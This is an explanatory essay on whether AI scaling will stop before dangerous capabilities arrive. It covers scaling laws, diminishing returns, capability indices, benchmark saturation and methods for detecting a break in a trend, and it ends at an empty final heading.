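# Will AI scaling stop before dangerous capabilities arrive? The evidence on diminishing returns and the case against relying on a limit

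## What scaling is and how its end could prevent a catastrophe

Scaling means improving AI systems by using more computing power, more data or larger models. It accounts for much of the progress since about 2020 in language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and agents that write software and do research. Scaling gets more expensive as it continues, and supplies of text, chips, electricity and investment are finite, so some people expect it to stop. Some of them expect it to stop before AI can cause a catastrophe. If they are right, much AI safety work is less urgent than it seems.

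Before the 2020s, most AI researchers looked for progress in architecture, the internal design of the network, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute. The error fell smoothly as all three grew, so developers could estimate how much a larger model would improve before paying to train it. Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, have credited these laws with the rapid growth of AI systems that followed. Scaling has been a central strategy of the leading developers ever since.

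### Making and running a language model

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers set those numbers in stages.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer splits an enormous body of text and code into tokens (words or fragments of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to give the tokens that actually came next a higher probability. The model learns grammar and chemistry because they help with prediction; nobody programs them in. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the field's other techniques are mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

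The score for this stage is the pretraining loss, the average error of next-token prediction, which researchers also call log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on the next token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 50% gives 0.69. The pretraining loss is the average over all the tokens of a test text, and lower is better. It covers only pretraining, and it is hard to compare between companies because developers split text into tokens differently and test on different texts.

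A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or finish jobs, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. They show it examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a checker grades the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make successful kinds of attempts more likely. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. A harness, the surrounding software that supplies tools and files, then lets the model apply that knowledge.

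More computing can improve a model's answers even after training ends. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies, trying approaches and checking them, or it can work through a long job as an agent. The computing used for this is called inference compute. Developers have deliberately increased it since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

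Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as much compute as one with 100.

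### Two measures of capability

Loss measures prediction, whereas a catastrophe would come from what a model can do. Two broader measures dominate the debate about that.

One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from a research group that tracks trends in AI. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks, has a short useful life: once the best models score close to 100%, it can no longer tell them apart. Epoch AI gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks into one score. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, assigns each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is then

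1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so that a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. Many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, and these overlaps let the fit place all of them on one line. The units are arbitrary. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the group fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, stands at 126 in Epoch AI's data, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162.

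A model can score high on the index without being competent at a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

The other measure is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for risky abilities. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks, fits a curve to the model's success rate against the human time, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5, for example, has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded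 at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A time horizon measures how hard a task is. Many people take the name to mean how long an AI can work alone, but models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person.

The measure became famous for its trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Individual values are much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight. Equal multiples also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that a tenfold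 increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks behind its published figures, because too few of them are long. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement was also becoming more difficult.

### What the hope claims

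The hope is that AI capability will stop growing by itself before it reaches the level of dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could enable or cause catastrophic harm if safeguards are inadequate, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. Growth would stop at a natural limit, where science, data, energy or money runs out, without anyone having to decide to stop it. Capability would then plateau, meaning that it would not grow for years. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) call much the same idea a "technical plateau" in *AI Survival Stories*.

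People often run this hope together with other claims, which can be true while the hope is false.

A slowdown, which is easy to mistake for a plateau, delays a given level of capability but doesn't prevent it. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. If growth fell back to 6 points a year, a score 28 points above the present best would arrive in nearly five years instead of two. The extra years would be very valuable to anyone who used them to prepare.

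Many researchers believe that today's methods will never reach human-level AI, as the headline of Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* suggests. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini, a computer-security researcher, illustrates the reasoning with an analogy: building taller towers brings you closer to the moon, and so does a hot-air balloon, but neither will get you there. This may well be true of language models. But the claim is about matching people in all areas, and a system could fall short in many of them and still be expert at breaking into computer networks.

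The claim does not require a plateau either. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* uses that word, but its author came to regret it and in June 2026 compared language models to chess engines. Each new version of the engine Stockfish easily beats the last, with no end in sight, yet chess engines are not going to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things while always lacking other abilities. Anyone reassured by this is assuming that the missing abilities are the ones a catastrophe would require, and that no other method will supply them.

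The remaining claim is that governments or companies will choose to stop. OpenAI has promised to advocate international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop", and Fortune (2026) reported in September that Pachocki had called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Such deliberate limits, called pacing, are a safety measure, since people can set them below a dangerous level and check whether developers comply. Nobody chooses where a natural limit falls, because it depends on science and economics. The two ideas tend to appeal to people with opposite expectations, since pacing makes most sense to those who expect capability to keep growing without it.

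### The four conditions

For the hope to come true, all of the following have to hold.

1. A limit exists. At some point capability stops growing, as opposed to growing more slowly or at greater cost. The evidence here is the trend in pretraining loss, together with the supply of data, chips, electricity and money. The latest loss figures point away from a nearby limit: Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a set of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

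2. The limit holds on every route to greater capability. Pretraining could flatten while reinforcement learning, inference compute or better algorithms carried on, so the evidence on those other routes belongs here. Something close to this has already happened. OpenAI's base models, the products of pretraining alone, barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, by the reading in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), yet the finished models went from 126 to 153 on the ECI. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, looked at reasoning models that anyone can download, and estimated that their ECI scores rise about half as fast as the overall trend even when pretraining loss stays the same.

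3. The limit lies below the dangerous level. Tests of what current models can already do in fields such as cybersecurity and biology bear on this most directly, since a plateau that begins after a model has acquired a dangerous capability comes too late to prevent it. Loss curves are little help. When OpenAI published its figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI catastrophe for many years, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

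4. The limit lasts. A plateau that ends after five years, when somebody finds a better method or builds cheaper chips, has only delayed the danger. The evidence is the record of past breakthroughs and the growing part that AI plays in AI research. For each day of work by OpenAI's human researchers, Fortune reported, the company's AI agents now turn out over three days' worth of research.

The first condition looks the easiest to meet, because physics guarantees some ceiling on growth. But a ceiling that high does not help meet the third condition. The same limit has to meet both, and the lower it has to be, the harder it is to argue that it exists. All four conditions are also much less likely to hold together than any one of them is alone. If each has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

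### From a forecast to a plan

So far the hope is a forecast, which a person can hold with 20% or 90% confidence and revise as evidence comes in without changing anything else. It becomes a plan when somebody does less about safety because of it. For example, a funder might drop research on controlling AI systems, or a legislator might vote against a testing requirement because they expect the technology to stall soon.

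That step needs its own argument. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* criticizes a popular version, which says that language models can never be AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board), so the field needs a new paradigm, and therefore AGI is too far off to worry about. The essay argues that even a reader who accepts the first two claims should reject the inference to the third, because how far off AGI is depends on how much of a new paradigm the field needs. The most recent landmarks on the essay's list, chatbots and long chains of reasoning, came only two years apart.

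A natural limit is appealing partly because no one has to work for it. Stories of survival through a technical plateau "require very little of us", as Cappelen and colleagues put it, whereas a ban, or reliable oversight of powerful systems, takes a great deal of effort. This also makes relying on a limit a strange plan, because the people who do so take no steps to make it arrive, or to lower the level at which it arrives. If it doesn't arrive, they will need the measures they put off, some of which take years to build. Someone can think a plateau more likely than not and still want those measures in place.

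## What diminishing returns mean in a scaling law

The scaling laws that led companies to build large models have always predicted diminishing returns, where each new model costs far more than the last and seems to improve by less. People who think scaling is ending often point to this pattern, but it can occur without any limit being near.

### The formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then fitted one formula to the losses:

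L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants that researchers estimate from the data. A/N^α is the loss from the model being too small, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the loss from training on too little text, and β sets how fast it shrinks as the amount of text grows.

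E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. It is above zero because text is not fully predictable. After "I really like", even an ideal model could not predict with certainty whether "chocolate" or "music" comes next. Scaling can shrink only the other two terms, which together make up the reducible loss.

OpenAI's earlier laws, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), had no E. Loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.050, although they noted that it would have to flatten out before reaching zero. They advised developers to spend new compute mostly on size, so that ten times the compute would go to a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed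 the disagreement partly to the earlier team's use of one training schedule for runs of every length, which distorted the measured value of data. To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and had used about the same compute.

The constants published for Chinchilla were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The published constants did not match the recovered data, and they implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, when Chinchilla had used 20. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the error worse. The corrected fit gives about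 20 tokens per parameter, so the practical advice did not change.

Developers now deliberately depart from that ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that a smaller model trained on much more text is cheaper to run.

### What ten times the compute buys

In these symbols, the rule of thumb for training compute is 6 × N × D. With a fixed budget, a larger model therefore has to train on less text, which lowers one term of the reducible loss and raises the other. At the best split the two terms balance, and as the budget C grows they shrink at the same rate:

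reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published values of 0.34 and 0.28, the exponent is −(0.34 × 0.28)/0.62, or about −0.15. Ten times the compute then removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. The table shows this for a developer who starts with a reducible loss of 100 (in arbitrary units) and always splits the budget optimally.

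| Compute | Reducible loss | Fall since the previous row | Fall per unit of added compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | |
| 10 | 70.2 | 29.8 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 49.3 | 20.9 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 34.6 | 14.7 | 0.016 |

Returns diminish even though the law holds perfectly in every row. Each unit of compute reduces the loss by about a fourteenth as much as it did one row earlier. The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues are more favorable to scaling, with an exponent of about −0.18, but returns still diminish. With these constants, ten times the compute removes 34% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute.

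Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's essay on scaling, gave a much more alarming figure when he pointed out that under Kaplan's law, halving the loss takes a million times the compute. This is correct (an exponent of 0.05 means doubling the compute twenty times), but it refers to the total loss, including the part that no model could remove. In the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97 and the irremovable part, E, is 1.82, so no amount of compute could halve the total. Ten times the compute would lower the total by less than 3%, but it would remove a third of the loss above E.

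The formula is a poor guide to how close today's models are to the limit E, because the original and corrected estimates of E differ by 0.12, almost as much as Chinchilla's whole reducible loss of 0.16. Even if AI progress stopped at E, the resulting model would be very capable, since it would predict text as well as anything could, including the next line of a correct proof or a working program.

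If a developer increases only model size or only training data, loss levels off at a higher value than if both grow. Kaplan and colleagues warned of this in 2020. Under the corrected formula, if a developer kept Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, about half of its reducible loss would remain however large they made the model. Reusing the same text many times also causes overfitting, in which the model learns the peculiarities of its training data instead of patterns that carry over to new text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a term for overfitting, and its formula reduces to Hoffmann's when data are plentiful and the model sees each text once.

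### Falling short of the law

In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next large model had fallen short of the company's hopes and that three leading developers were seeing diminishing returns. The economist Scott Sumner discussed the report in Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns*. He argued that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not know ten times as much after reading a hundred more, and that the same might well be true of language models.

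The writer known as Gwern replied in the comments that this was true and that the field had measured it long ago. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," Gwern wrote, adding that developers were using the laws that describe this to design their models. A result worse than those laws predict would be news. Gwern's one-sentence note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* defines the phrase in the same way. So if the law predicts that ten times the compute will remove 30% of the reducible loss, a model that achieves 30% has matched the prediction, even if it feels underwhelming to use, while one that achieves 10% has fallen short.

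This is the right test for the first of the four conditions, but outsiders can rarely apply it. Gwern listed several things that the 2024 rumours might have meant:

- the training run had broken down
- the model had trained normally but predicted text less well than expected
- data centres had not yet allowed a large enough increase in compute
- the model predicted text as well as expected but did no better on benchmarks
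- benchmark scores had risen but users saw no difference

Only some of these would be bad news for scaling. If compute increased only tenfold, for example, anyone should have expected a modest improvement.

Even a real shortfall in loss can have causes other than a limit to scaling. A developer who trains a small model on extra text to make it cheaper to run will get a higher loss than a larger model could have reached with the same compute. Poor tuning can also raise the loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters while varying settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 it was clearly visible, and with 256 they could fit it accurately. Their larger models were easier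 to tune, which is reassuring for companies that can afford only one full-size run. Still, a disappointing run may be due more to the developer's choices than to any property of scaling.

A result can also be better than forecast. The faster fall in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain described is an example, though they measured it against time and Gwern's test requires measuring it against compute.

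Ord makes a related distinction, between three questions that people tend to merge when they ask whether scaling is over.

Does the law still hold? This is Gwern's question, and it concerns only the relation between resources and loss.

Progress could slow even if the scaling law held, because developers could stop increasing training compute as quickly. Ord calculates that GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. With the law's published constants, a 70-fold increase removes about 48% of the reducible loss, compared with 30% for a tenfold increase. Someone who expects every new model to feel like as big an improvement as GPT-4 did is expecting a 70-fold increase in compute each time.

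Each tenfold increase might bring large practical benefits at one point and small ones at another, even for the same fall in loss. Developers may have already used the most informative text, for instance, so that further data teach the model little that is useful. But the benefits could also grow faster than the loss falls. A developer earns nothing from accounting work if its model is slightly too unreliable to run a company's accounts, but might earn a great deal with a slightly better model.

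Ord's own answers, given before OpenAI published its 2026 figures, were that the scaling law may well hold, that growth in pretraining compute had slowed from more than tenfold a year to less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase had become less useful. All three can be true at once. Only the first is about whether the scaling law fails, and the other two describe a slowdown that could reverse if companies built more data centres or found better data.

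### Why loss is a poor guide to abilities

Ord's question about practical worth is the hardest of the three because loss is an average over every token. Most tokens test spelling, grammar or common phrases. The few that test whether the model can find the flaw in a proof barely affect the average, so a small change in loss could come with a large change in that skill or none at all.

Researchers have tried to connect the two with mixed success. Lourie and colleagues report earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. On other tasks, scores stayed flat and then jumped, got worse as models grew, or got worse and then recovered. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that when developers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks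 follows a simple power law in training compute.

The researchers disagree partly because some hold more constant than others. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even across different architectures, if they trained on the same data. But developers often change their data and what they do after pretraining. Ivanov's finding that open models keep improving on the ECI at a fixed loss is what one would expect from such changes. Loss is therefore most useful for comparing models from one developer that share a training recipe.

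### Why test scores flatten

Benchmarks measure abilities more directly, but because no score can exceed 100%, any model that keeps improving must eventually produce a flat line.

Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, and its test score follows the S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that Epoch AI uses for its index. Starting from 50%, the score might rise to 73%, 88%, 95% and then 98%. Ability has grown steadily throughout, but the gains in score shrink from 23 points to 3 because the curve flattens near 100%. On a chart of the scores, progress would appear to have nearly stopped.

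The last few points can also matter more than the earlier ones. Going from 90% to 95% accuracy halves the number of mistakes. On a job of 100 steps that fails if any step is wrong, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds in 90%. On a benchmark of single steps, the two models would score less than one point apart. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never fixes one, so success rates on real jobs are higher.

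Scores on some tests level off before 100%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves that every task has a ceiling, set by how much of the right answer the prompt determines. If a question is ambiguous, no model of any size can always give the expected reply. Writing benchmarks tend to level off well below 100%, whereas the mathematics benchmarks that have levelled off did so near 100%. Extra information, such as a search tool or a clearer question, can raise the ceiling where facts were missing, but not where the answer is a matter of taste. This limit on AI is real, but it offers little comfort about catastrophe, because whether an attack on a computer network works does not depend on taste.

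### What a flattening curve can show

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) shows how much depends on the choice of curve. Shukla plots scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, against training compute. The curve climbs steeply, passes 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOP and levels off near 95%. Its slope at 10²⁵ FLOP is about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, falling to about 3 at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. Shukla summarizes the return as 1 to 2 points per tenfold increase and concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI.

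The curve does show that models have little room left to improve on MMLU-Pro. That matters to someone deciding whether to pay ten times as much for a model that answers such questions slightly better.

Shukla's curve cannot show that the models' abilities are levelling off. Shukla chose a sigmoid, which levels off whatever the data, and anchored it to just two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. Many curves pass through two points, and some keep rising for much longer. Shukla reports that other families of curve agreed closely at high compute, but the ones named in the essay all level off too. The shaded uncertainty band reflects changes in only one exponent, so it leaves out the possibility that the curve's shape is wrong.

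Shukla's exponent for compute, 0.34, is a mistake. In Hoffmann's formula, 0.34 is the exponent for model size, and the exponent for compute is about 0.15. With 0.34, ten times the compute would remove 54% of the reducible loss instead of 30%, which would tend to make the curve reach its ceiling too early.

The step from the score to AGI is even weaker. Shukla treats 90% on MMLU-Pro as a stand-in for AGI, but by the essay's own curve the best models of 2025 had already about reached that score, and none of them could replace a competent office worker. Since models can nearly complete the test without having the ability in question, it is a poor way to judge whether that ability has stopped growing. Shukla's claim is about scale alone, however, and he expects progress to continue through more efficient designs, better post-training and letting models think for longer.

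*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also uses sigmoids, but more carefully. It estimates the score a developer could expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, once post-training is done. The researchers gathered results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each level of compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, which shows what is attainable without relying on a few outliers. They then fitted a sigmoid to those estimates and called it a capability boundary.

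Their work improves on the two-point curve in three ways. They let the data determine where the curve levels off, instead of assuming a ceiling. They found that the sigmoid did about as well as a more flexible curve. Most importantly, they fitted the boundary to older models and checked it against newer ones. If developers had learned to get more out of the same compute, too many of the newer models would land above the old boundary.

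On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the boundary hardly moved, and the share of new models under it stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the boundary kept moving up because newer models scored higher than older ones with the same pretraining compute. A ceiling measured for mathematics in 2024 would have been out of date within months.

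Zhang and colleagues' results on MMLU-Pro differ from those in Shukla's chart. They estimate an attainable score of 56% at 10²⁴ FLOP, and larger models still have a clear advantage over smaller ones. Most of their models are open and used much less compute than the leading commercial systems, so they are on the steep part of the curve. Scale can therefore appear to matter a great deal or hardly at all on the same benchmark, depending on which models a researcher includes.

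Zhang and colleagues also found that the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose between the earliest and latest models in their data, from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro and from 3% to 94% on the mathematics problems. Some of that rise probably came from training small models on far more text, which takes more compute. But on mathematics, the attainable score also rose at fixed compute, so better methods must account for part of the gain.

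They checked each boundary only within the range of compute that both older and newer models covered, so even their well-tested curves are no evidence about what a model with a hundred times more compute would score. They also warn that a new kind of training could raise a boundary that had been stable.

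## What observations would show that scaling had stopped

People who say that scaling has stopped usually point to one of the signs in the table. Each would be some evidence of a stop, but most can also have ordinary causes, such as a developer choosing to release a cheaper model.

| Sign | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A disappointing release | One developer had trouble or aimed for a cheaper model | Whether other developers are still improving |
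| A saturated benchmark | Models have little left to gain on that test | Whether they are improving at harder tasks |
| Loss above the fitted law at known compute | A training recipe no longer scales as expected | Whether other data or later training make up for it |
| A downward break in a composite index | Progress has slowed across many tests | Whether the slowdown is general and will last |
| Longer gaps between records | Progress or release schedules have slowed | Which of the two has slowed |
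| Falling investment | Compute will probably grow more slowly | How far better methods can replace compute |
| Stalled models inside several laboratories | Current methods have stopped working | Whether a new method will restart progress |

### Disappointing releases and gaps between records

A disappointing release is the weakest of these signs because it concerns only one company. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, scores 133 on the ECI in Epoch AI's data, only 3 points more than a model Anthropic had released nearly ten months earlier. But ten days after Meta's release, OpenAI released o3, which scores 147. Users' impressions can also mislead. GPT-5 underwhelmed many people in August 2025, but it scored 150.0, almost exactly on the trend line for reasoning models, which stood at 150.1.

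The time between records depends on every developer, so it is somewhat better evidence. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days, and the median lead since GPT-4 has been about seven weeks. A three-month gap is therefore unremarkable, but a six-month gap would be worth investigating.

The count includes every increase, however small, and scores change when Epoch AI refits the index. In the data behind the count, GPT-5.5 Pro led the newer Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0. In the data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7. That change alone moved the date of the latest record from 23 April to 9 June.

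### Benchmark saturation

Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best models all score near its ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and separated saturation from stagnation. On a stagnated benchmark, the best models also score about the same, but well below the ceiling. They may lack some ability, or the test may be noisy or faulty, and a new kind of model could pull ahead again. Only stagnation could be a sign of a limit to AI, because a saturated benchmark has few questions left that the best models get wrong.

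Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and saturation = e^(−R²)

In this formula, s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is near 1 when the gap between the scores is small compared with SE. Suppose the best model gets 91% on a test of 400 questions and the fifth-best gets 89%. The researchers treat a test of n questions as if it had √n, in this case 20, to keep very large tests from dominating. The standard error is then 9.5 percentage points and the index is 0.96, which they class as very high. With all 400 questions counted, the standard error would be 2.1 points and the index 0.41, which is only moderate.

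Under the standard settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, but that count depends on the settings. Changing them leaves the ranking of benchmarks much the same, yet fewer than half of the benchmarks stay in the same saturation class out of five. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, because the true ceiling is rarely known, so a benchmark with five models stuck at 40% would look saturated.

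Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though the difference could be chance. Larger benchmarks were saturated less often. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private. Scores on any single benchmark will probably flatten within a few years, whether or not AI keeps improving.

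Faulty tests can flatten a benchmark sooner. SWE-bench Verified measures whether models can fix real software bugs. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of its most frequently failed tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares scores on this benchmark with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but spanned 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, so the coding scores alone would have hidden most of the difference between them.

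Several of the hardest tests now leave almost no room for higher scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (hacking). Charts of these scores will be nearly flat even if later models are much better.

Developers often stop reporting a test at this stage. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for the older tests MMLU and MATH-500 in the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. It warns that developers may also omit a test because of its cost or because the result would not help them, so a missing score is not evidence of saturation.

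Combining benchmarks, as the ECI does, only postpones the problem. If a model answered nearly every question correctly on every test in the index, any sufficiently high capability estimate would fit its scores equally well. The fitting procedure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also penalises extreme values, so it would tend to underestimate such a model's capability. Unless Epoch AI keeps adding harder tests, the index could level off while models are still improving.

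### Loss, investment and unreleased models

Loss is an attractive check on benchmarks because models have not yet reached the limit of how far it can improve. Before a large run, a developer would record the loss that a scaling law predicts, then measure the finished model's loss on held-out text, which is text not used in training. If several well-tuned runs had higher loss than predicted, that training recipe would have stopped scaling as expected.

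Capability could still be growing through reinforcement learning even if pretraining loss had stopped falling. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, although their pretraining loss was roughly the same.

Loss is also hard to compare when the training data differ, since a model can do well on a test text because it trained on similar text. For this reason, when Patel and Han (2026) compared models trained on datasets from different years in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss, although the results were noisier.

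A flat stretch in loss is ambiguous unless we know how much compute went into each model. OpenAI's loss fell slowly until early 2026. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that this was because the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. If so, the scaling law could have held throughout, and the slow decline would be evidence about OpenAI's engineering.

Falling investment would suggest that investors expect less from AI, or that capital has become more expensive for everyone. Either could slow the growth of compute, but capability would probably keep rising for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better methods alone, with training compute held fixed, would raise capability at a little over half the overall rate. The estimate is rough, ranging from about a fifth to nine tenths.

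The best early sign that scaling had stopped would be larger models failing to improve inside the companies developing them, because developers can test a model before they release it. One company's failure could be due to a bug or a bad decision, but those explanations would be much less plausible if several companies had trained much larger models with different recipes and seen no improvement.

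### Testing for a break in a trend

A downward break in the ECI would be better evidence than a flat benchmark, but scores scatter around any trend, so it is easy to see a bend that isn't there. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more careful way to decide whether a trend has changed. Epoch AI designed the method to look for an acceleration, but most of it would also work for a slowdown.

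The method starts with eight candidate curves for capability over time. One is a straight line. Another is two lines, one for models with reasoning and one for models without. A third is a line that can bend at a date chosen by the fitting program, but only if the bend improves the fit enough to outweigh a penalty for added complexity. The other five curve upward at different rates, and the most extreme is a hyperbola that would reach infinity at a definite date.

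A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI compares the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fits each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and predicts the later scores. It then adds the next model, refits every curve and predicts again, repeating this until the series ends. The best curve has the smallest root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large misses. Epoch AI decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by predictions up to six months ahead. A longer period would be a harder test, but the series is short.

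The last step checks whether the result depends on a few unusual models. Epoch AI leaves out one model at a time, or a 10% block at a time for daily data, and compares the curves again. Any curve that beats the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joins the set of best-performing curves. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. When the set contains several curves, the data may show that the trend has changed without showing the new rate.

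The method would need two changes to detect a stop. Its five curved candidates can only bend upward, so the list would need curves that level off. The standard dataset is a bigger problem because it includes only models that set a record on release. After a complete stop there would be no new records, so no new data, and the old trend would appear intact. Epoch AI also runs the test on a version of the dataset that carries the best score forward from day to day, which would show a flat line after a stop.

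One developer can also change the combined trend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist looked at each company's best scores separately and argued that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic didn't speed up until late 2025. By the same reasoning, the top score would flatten if the leading company stalled, even if competitors a few points behind were improving as fast as ever.

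### How long detection takes

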